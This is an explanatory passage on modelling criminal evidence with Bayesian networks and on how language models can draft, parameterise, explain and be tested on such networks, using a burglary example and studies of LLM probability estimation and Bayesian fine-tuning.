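The fourth step should also cover what each source knew when they spoke. Mortera and Thompson (2025), in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, describe a murder suspect who claims that he only witnessed the killing and that the killer was Samoan. A DNA profile from the scene is much more common among Samoans than in most other populations. Mortera and Thompson put the probability that a guilty suspect would tell this story at 5% if he had not seen the DNA report and 100% if he had, because the story fits the report conveniently. A list of evidence that omits when he learned of the report would miss this difference.

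### Bayesian networks

The rucksack calculation is a small Bayesian network. In this kind of diagram, each hypothesis or item of evidence is a node, and arrows show which nodes depend directly on which others. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every state of the nodes that point to it.

| Node | Arrow from | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect is the burglar | none | the prior |
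| The burglar carried a red rucksack | the suspect is the burglar | 60% if he is, 5% if he isn't |
| The neighbour reports a red rucksack | the burglar carried a red rucksack | 90% if so, 5% if not |
| The taxi driver reports a red rucksack | the burglar carried a red rucksack | 90% if so, 5% if not |

Both witnesses could report a red rucksack because the burglar carried one and both saw it, or because he didn't and both made the same mistake. Adding up these two possibilities under each hypothesis gives:

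if the suspect did it: 0.60 × 0.9² + 0.40 × 0.05² = 48.7%

if somebody else did: 0.05 × 0.9² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 4.3%

The likelihood ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or 11.4. More witnesses could never raise it above 12 (60% divided by 5%), because they only help to establish what the burglar carried. If the taxi driver had heard the neighbour's account before giving his own, the network would also need an arrow from the neighbour's report to the driver's.

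Software can do this arithmetic for much larger networks. Neil, Fenton and colleagues (2019) note in *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging* that standard programs calculate exact answers when every node has a fixed set of possible states. They also suggest building separate networks for the prosecution and the defence, then giving more weight to the one that better explains the facts. This could help when a language model builds a single network that leaves out the defence's account.

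van Leeuwen and Hampson, in *Casing the Joint*, built a network of 51 nodes for a real supermarket robbery in the Netherlands. It shows how much dependence can matter. After the make of the car had raised the probability of guilt from 73% to 87%, two more items about the same car raised it only to 89%. Those two items had separate likelihood ratios of 12 and 14, which multiply to 168, but together they increased the odds by a factor of only about 1.2. Over the whole case, multiplying the separate ratios would give about 145 billion, whereas the network's combined ratio was about 5 million.

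Some evidence concerns what happened, and some concerns whether the defendant did it. *Events and identity in probabilistic models of legal evidence* argues that ordinary networks need a richer language to show how these two kinds of inference support each other. The rucksack network represents both questions in one node, but a case with several unknown offenders would be much harder to draw.

### How a model can help draft a network

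Drawing a network by hand takes time, and two careful people may draw different ones. In *Investigating the value of qualitative Bayesian networks of complete cases*, Hampson and van Leeuwen separately drew networks from the same robbery verdict. One spent about three hours and first produced a diagram with 23 nodes, while the other spent nine and a half hours and produced one with 52. Both changed their diagrams when they had to fill in the probabilities. A model's draft is therefore one of several possible readings of a case, and comparing two drafts can show where the case file is ambiguous.

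Models can already help with parts of this work. The *CHARLIE* system (2026) extracts possible nodes from forensic documents and keeps its output traceable, which would help with the second step of the procedure. In *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a model use descriptions of the nodes to draw the arrows between them. They report better results than earlier methods, especially when there is little or no data.

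Zhang and colleagues check the diagram by having the model describe it twice, once as a list of each node's parents and once as a list of arrows, and try again if the result is not a valid network. This can catch contradictions and loops, but a valid network can still be wrong about the case. In the burglary, a network with arrows running directly from guilt to each witness would be valid but would count the rucksack twice.

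*ANCHOR* (2026) addresses that problem by having a model group related factors under hidden causes, much as the rucksack node links the two witnesses. The model also supplies the probabilities. The method assumes all outcomes are equally likely beforehand. This assumption may suit a question with two evenly matched answers, but in the burglary it would turn a ratio of 57 into a 98% probability of guilt.

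Once software has calculated the result, a language model can help explain it. In *An exploratory study of hybrid explanation of Bayesian network derived likelihood ratios*, Keppens gives GPT-5.4 the Bayesian network alone, the network with the calculated probabilities, or the network with those probabilities and details of how information passes between nodes. In one example, a trace on a victim matches a suspect, with a likelihood ratio of about 37. A good explanation would show that this ratio depends mostly on the 2% chance of a coincidental match. Doubling that chance would roughly halve the ratio, to about 20.

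### Asking a model for the probabilities

A Bayesian network's conclusions are only as reliable as the probabilities in its tables. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could supply these probabilities for 80 published networks in fields such as medicine and engineering. The researchers gave the models each network's diagram and a description of each node, then compared the models' estimates with the published tables.

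All the non-reasoning models came closer to the published tables than a program that treated every outcome as equally likely. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek R1 did worse than comparable models without a reasoning mode, so the long reasoning that helps with calculation did not help them estimate how common things are. Asking about each possible outcome separately usually worked better than asking for all the probabilities at once.

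These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may know more. The networks were public, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training. Doing better than assigning equal probability to every outcome is also a low standard. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on networks whose probabilities were mostly close to 0% or 100% and worst on those with less certain outcomes, a sign of overconfidence. Nafar and colleagues say such estimates should serve only as a starting point in high-stakes work.

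A small amount of real data improves them considerably. Nafar and colleagues treat the model's estimate as if it came from a certain number of earlier observations, then add the real ones:

new estimate = (weight × model's estimate + cases observed) / (weight + total observations)

Suppose a model estimates that 5% of innocent people would have matching glass on their jackets, and we give this estimate the weight of 10 observations. A survey finds such glass on 4 of 40 jackets. The combined estimate is (10 × 0.05 + 4) / (10 + 40), or 9%. This lowers the glass's likelihood ratio from 10 to 5.6, and the probability of guilt from 22% to 14%. In the 80 networks, combining GPT-4o's estimates with 3 observations gave results closer to the published tables than using 30 observations alone.

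The numbers in a Bayesian network's probability tables can also come from statistics in scientific papers, as Gottal and Matthes (2026) propose in *Verifiable Parameterization of Bayesian Networks from Scientific Literature*. A lawyer can check a figure from a named survey and ask whether the people surveyed resemble the suspect, which is much harder with a number from a model's memory.

### Exact arithmetic on invented numbers

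The main weakness of this approach is that exact arithmetic can make guesses look like measurements. The burglary calculation has three main ratios: 11.4 for the witnesses, 10 for the glass and 0.5 for the flatmate. If each were wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the combined ratio would be either 7 or 454. With 200 other possible burglars, the probability of guilt would then be either 3% or 69%, even with correct arithmetic.

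The Dutch robbery network has the same problem. It started from a probability of guilt of 0.01%, based on a rough count of gun-owning men in the area. The last piece of evidence came from a witness who had at first recognised only the robber's accent. After she heard who the defendant was, she said the robber was her former partner. Her identification had a likelihood ratio of 141 in the network, which raised the probability from 78% to the final 99.8%. Van Leeuwen and Hampson thought the ratio was much too high, though they had estimated the probabilities behind it themselves. With a ratio of 3, the final probability would have been about 91%.

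They found this and other problems by calculating the ratio for each item, tracking the probability as they added evidence, and trying every combination of 16 items. For example, six items about the gun had no combined effect, and six other items could keep the probability of guilt above 50% whatever the rest of the evidence showed. Software can run all three checks on a network that a model has drafted, but a person still has to decide which results look wrong.

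That judgment can be wrong too. Van Leeuwen and Hampson mostly trusted their intuition when it disagreed with the network, but acknowledged that it might be wrong. If someone adjusts a network until it agrees with their first impression, the result is only that impression expressed as a number. It is safer to change a table for a reason that does not depend on the result, such as finding out that the witness had learned the defendant's identity first.

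According to Hampson and van Leeuwen, parties have presented Bayesian analyses of whole cases to Dutch courts three times, twice for the prosecution and once for the defence. The courts declined to use any of them, citing doubts about the method's reliability. Hampson and van Leeuwen instead propose using the diagram without numbers as a second check on a judge's reasoning. Their own diagrams exposed no probability fallacies but revealed unstated assumptions and missing links between items. A diagram can show that two claims share a source, but an inverted probability or a neglected prior would be hard to see without numbers or a written conclusion.

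### Training a model to update its beliefs

Developers can also try to improve the model itself. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained three small open models to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model saw three flights, recommended one and learned which one a simulated user preferred. To do well, it had to work out from these choices how much the user cared about price, duration, number of stops and departure time.

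The researchers compared two kinds of training examples. In one, an assistant that already knew the user's preferences always recommended the right flight. In the other, a program that applied Bayes' rule recommended the best flight given what it had seen so far. Its early guesses were often wrong, but models that learned from them did better. The table shows how often Google's Gemma 2 (9B) chose the right option in the final round:

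| Task | No extra training | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The Bayesian program itself scored 81% on flights, where random guessing would score 33%. Although the models had trained only on flights, they also improved on the other two tasks. But all three tasks involved inferring a customer's preferences from their earlier choices. Qiu and colleagues did not test the method on legal evidence, and they left open whether it would help larger models or those with a reasoning mode.

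The right answers may have been worse training material because they rewarded a model for naming a flight that the evidence did not yet favour. Training a model on the outcomes of criminal cases could have a similar effect. If police later identified a burglar from new evidence, a model trained on the early file and the final answer might learn to be confident too soon.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines what the training changed in Gemma 2. The model trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the Bayesian program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on right answers. Changing the order of the evidence made no significant difference to either model. The researchers could also read estimates of the user's preferences from the models' internal activity. Altering those estimates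 partly changed the recommendations of the model with Bayesian training, so it seems to have learned more than a set of answers. But both models put more probability on their chosen flight than the Bayesian program did. In court, a model like this could favour the right hypothesis but give it too high a probability.

More accurate probabilities also do not guarantee better decisions. Sun and colleagues trained small models on invented data, hail forecasts and clinical notes. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved them but did not always improve the decisions, while rewarding good decisions improved those but had little effect on the probabilities. Training separately for probabilities and decisions improved both. A model that learns to predict verdicts could therefore get better at predicting them without getting better at estimating the probability of guilt.

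Qiu and colleagues also found that in simple tasks, having the model state its beliefs about the user and letting a program choose the flight worked better. This supports leaving the arithmetic to software. With human users, however, the trained models did better than the Bayesian program, whose exact calculations relied on the wrong assumption that people always choose according to their stated preferences.

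### Testing a model before use

A test needs new cases with answers already calculated. The burglary case would work if the prompt included all the probabilities in the network and the evidence table. Sun and colleagues favour complete problems like this because, if a prompt leaves something out, a wrong answer may only mean that the model filled the gap differently.

The test should include versions that differ in a single fact, so that the change in the answer shows what the model has taken into account:

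| Version | Correct answer | Sign of an error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 other possible burglars | 22% | |
| 1,000 other possible burglars | 5% | The answer barely changes, so the model is neglecting the base rate |
| 200 others, but the taxi driver only repeats what the neighbour told him | 13% | The answer stays at 22%, so the model is counting the neighbour twice |
| Number of others missing | A ratio of 57 and no single probability | The model gives one percentage as if the file supported it |

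Another pair should reverse the conditional. Suppose the glass is the only evidence, 100 people besides the suspect could have committed the burglary, and half of all burglars get glass on their jackets. In one version, 5% of innocent people have matching glass, so the probability of guilt is about 9%. In the other, 5% of people with matching glass are innocent, so the probability is 95%. A model that answers 95% both times has transposed the conditional in the first version. Items like the earlier clay question, in which each error leads to a different number, can help identify other mistakes.

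The test should score the number and the sentence explaining it separately, because a single mark could hide an error in the explanation. For example, a model might correctly calculate a 22% probability of guilt and then write that the suspect is "57 times more likely to be guilty than innocent". The test should also ask the model to summarise a long file that contains an expert's correct sentence, without mentioning probability in the instructions. A person who can recognise the fallacy should mark the summaries, since models often make the same errors as each other.

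A few runs are not enough to find occasional errors. If a model transposes the conditional in one summary out of 20, five runs would miss the error 77% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require 59 runs. The documents should also appear in different orders, as they did in Sun and colleagues' test, since the order should not affect the answer unless it carries information.

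When the file does not establish a prior, the model should say so, give the likelihood ratio of 57, and add that the probability of guilt would be 53% with 50 other possible burglars and 5% with 1,000. Refusing to assess the evidence should also count as an error. A model that always said the prior was missing would pass these items, so the test also needs files that give the number of other possible burglars somewhere easy to overlook, such as in a caretaker's remark that only 200 other people had a key to the courtyard behind the pharmacy.
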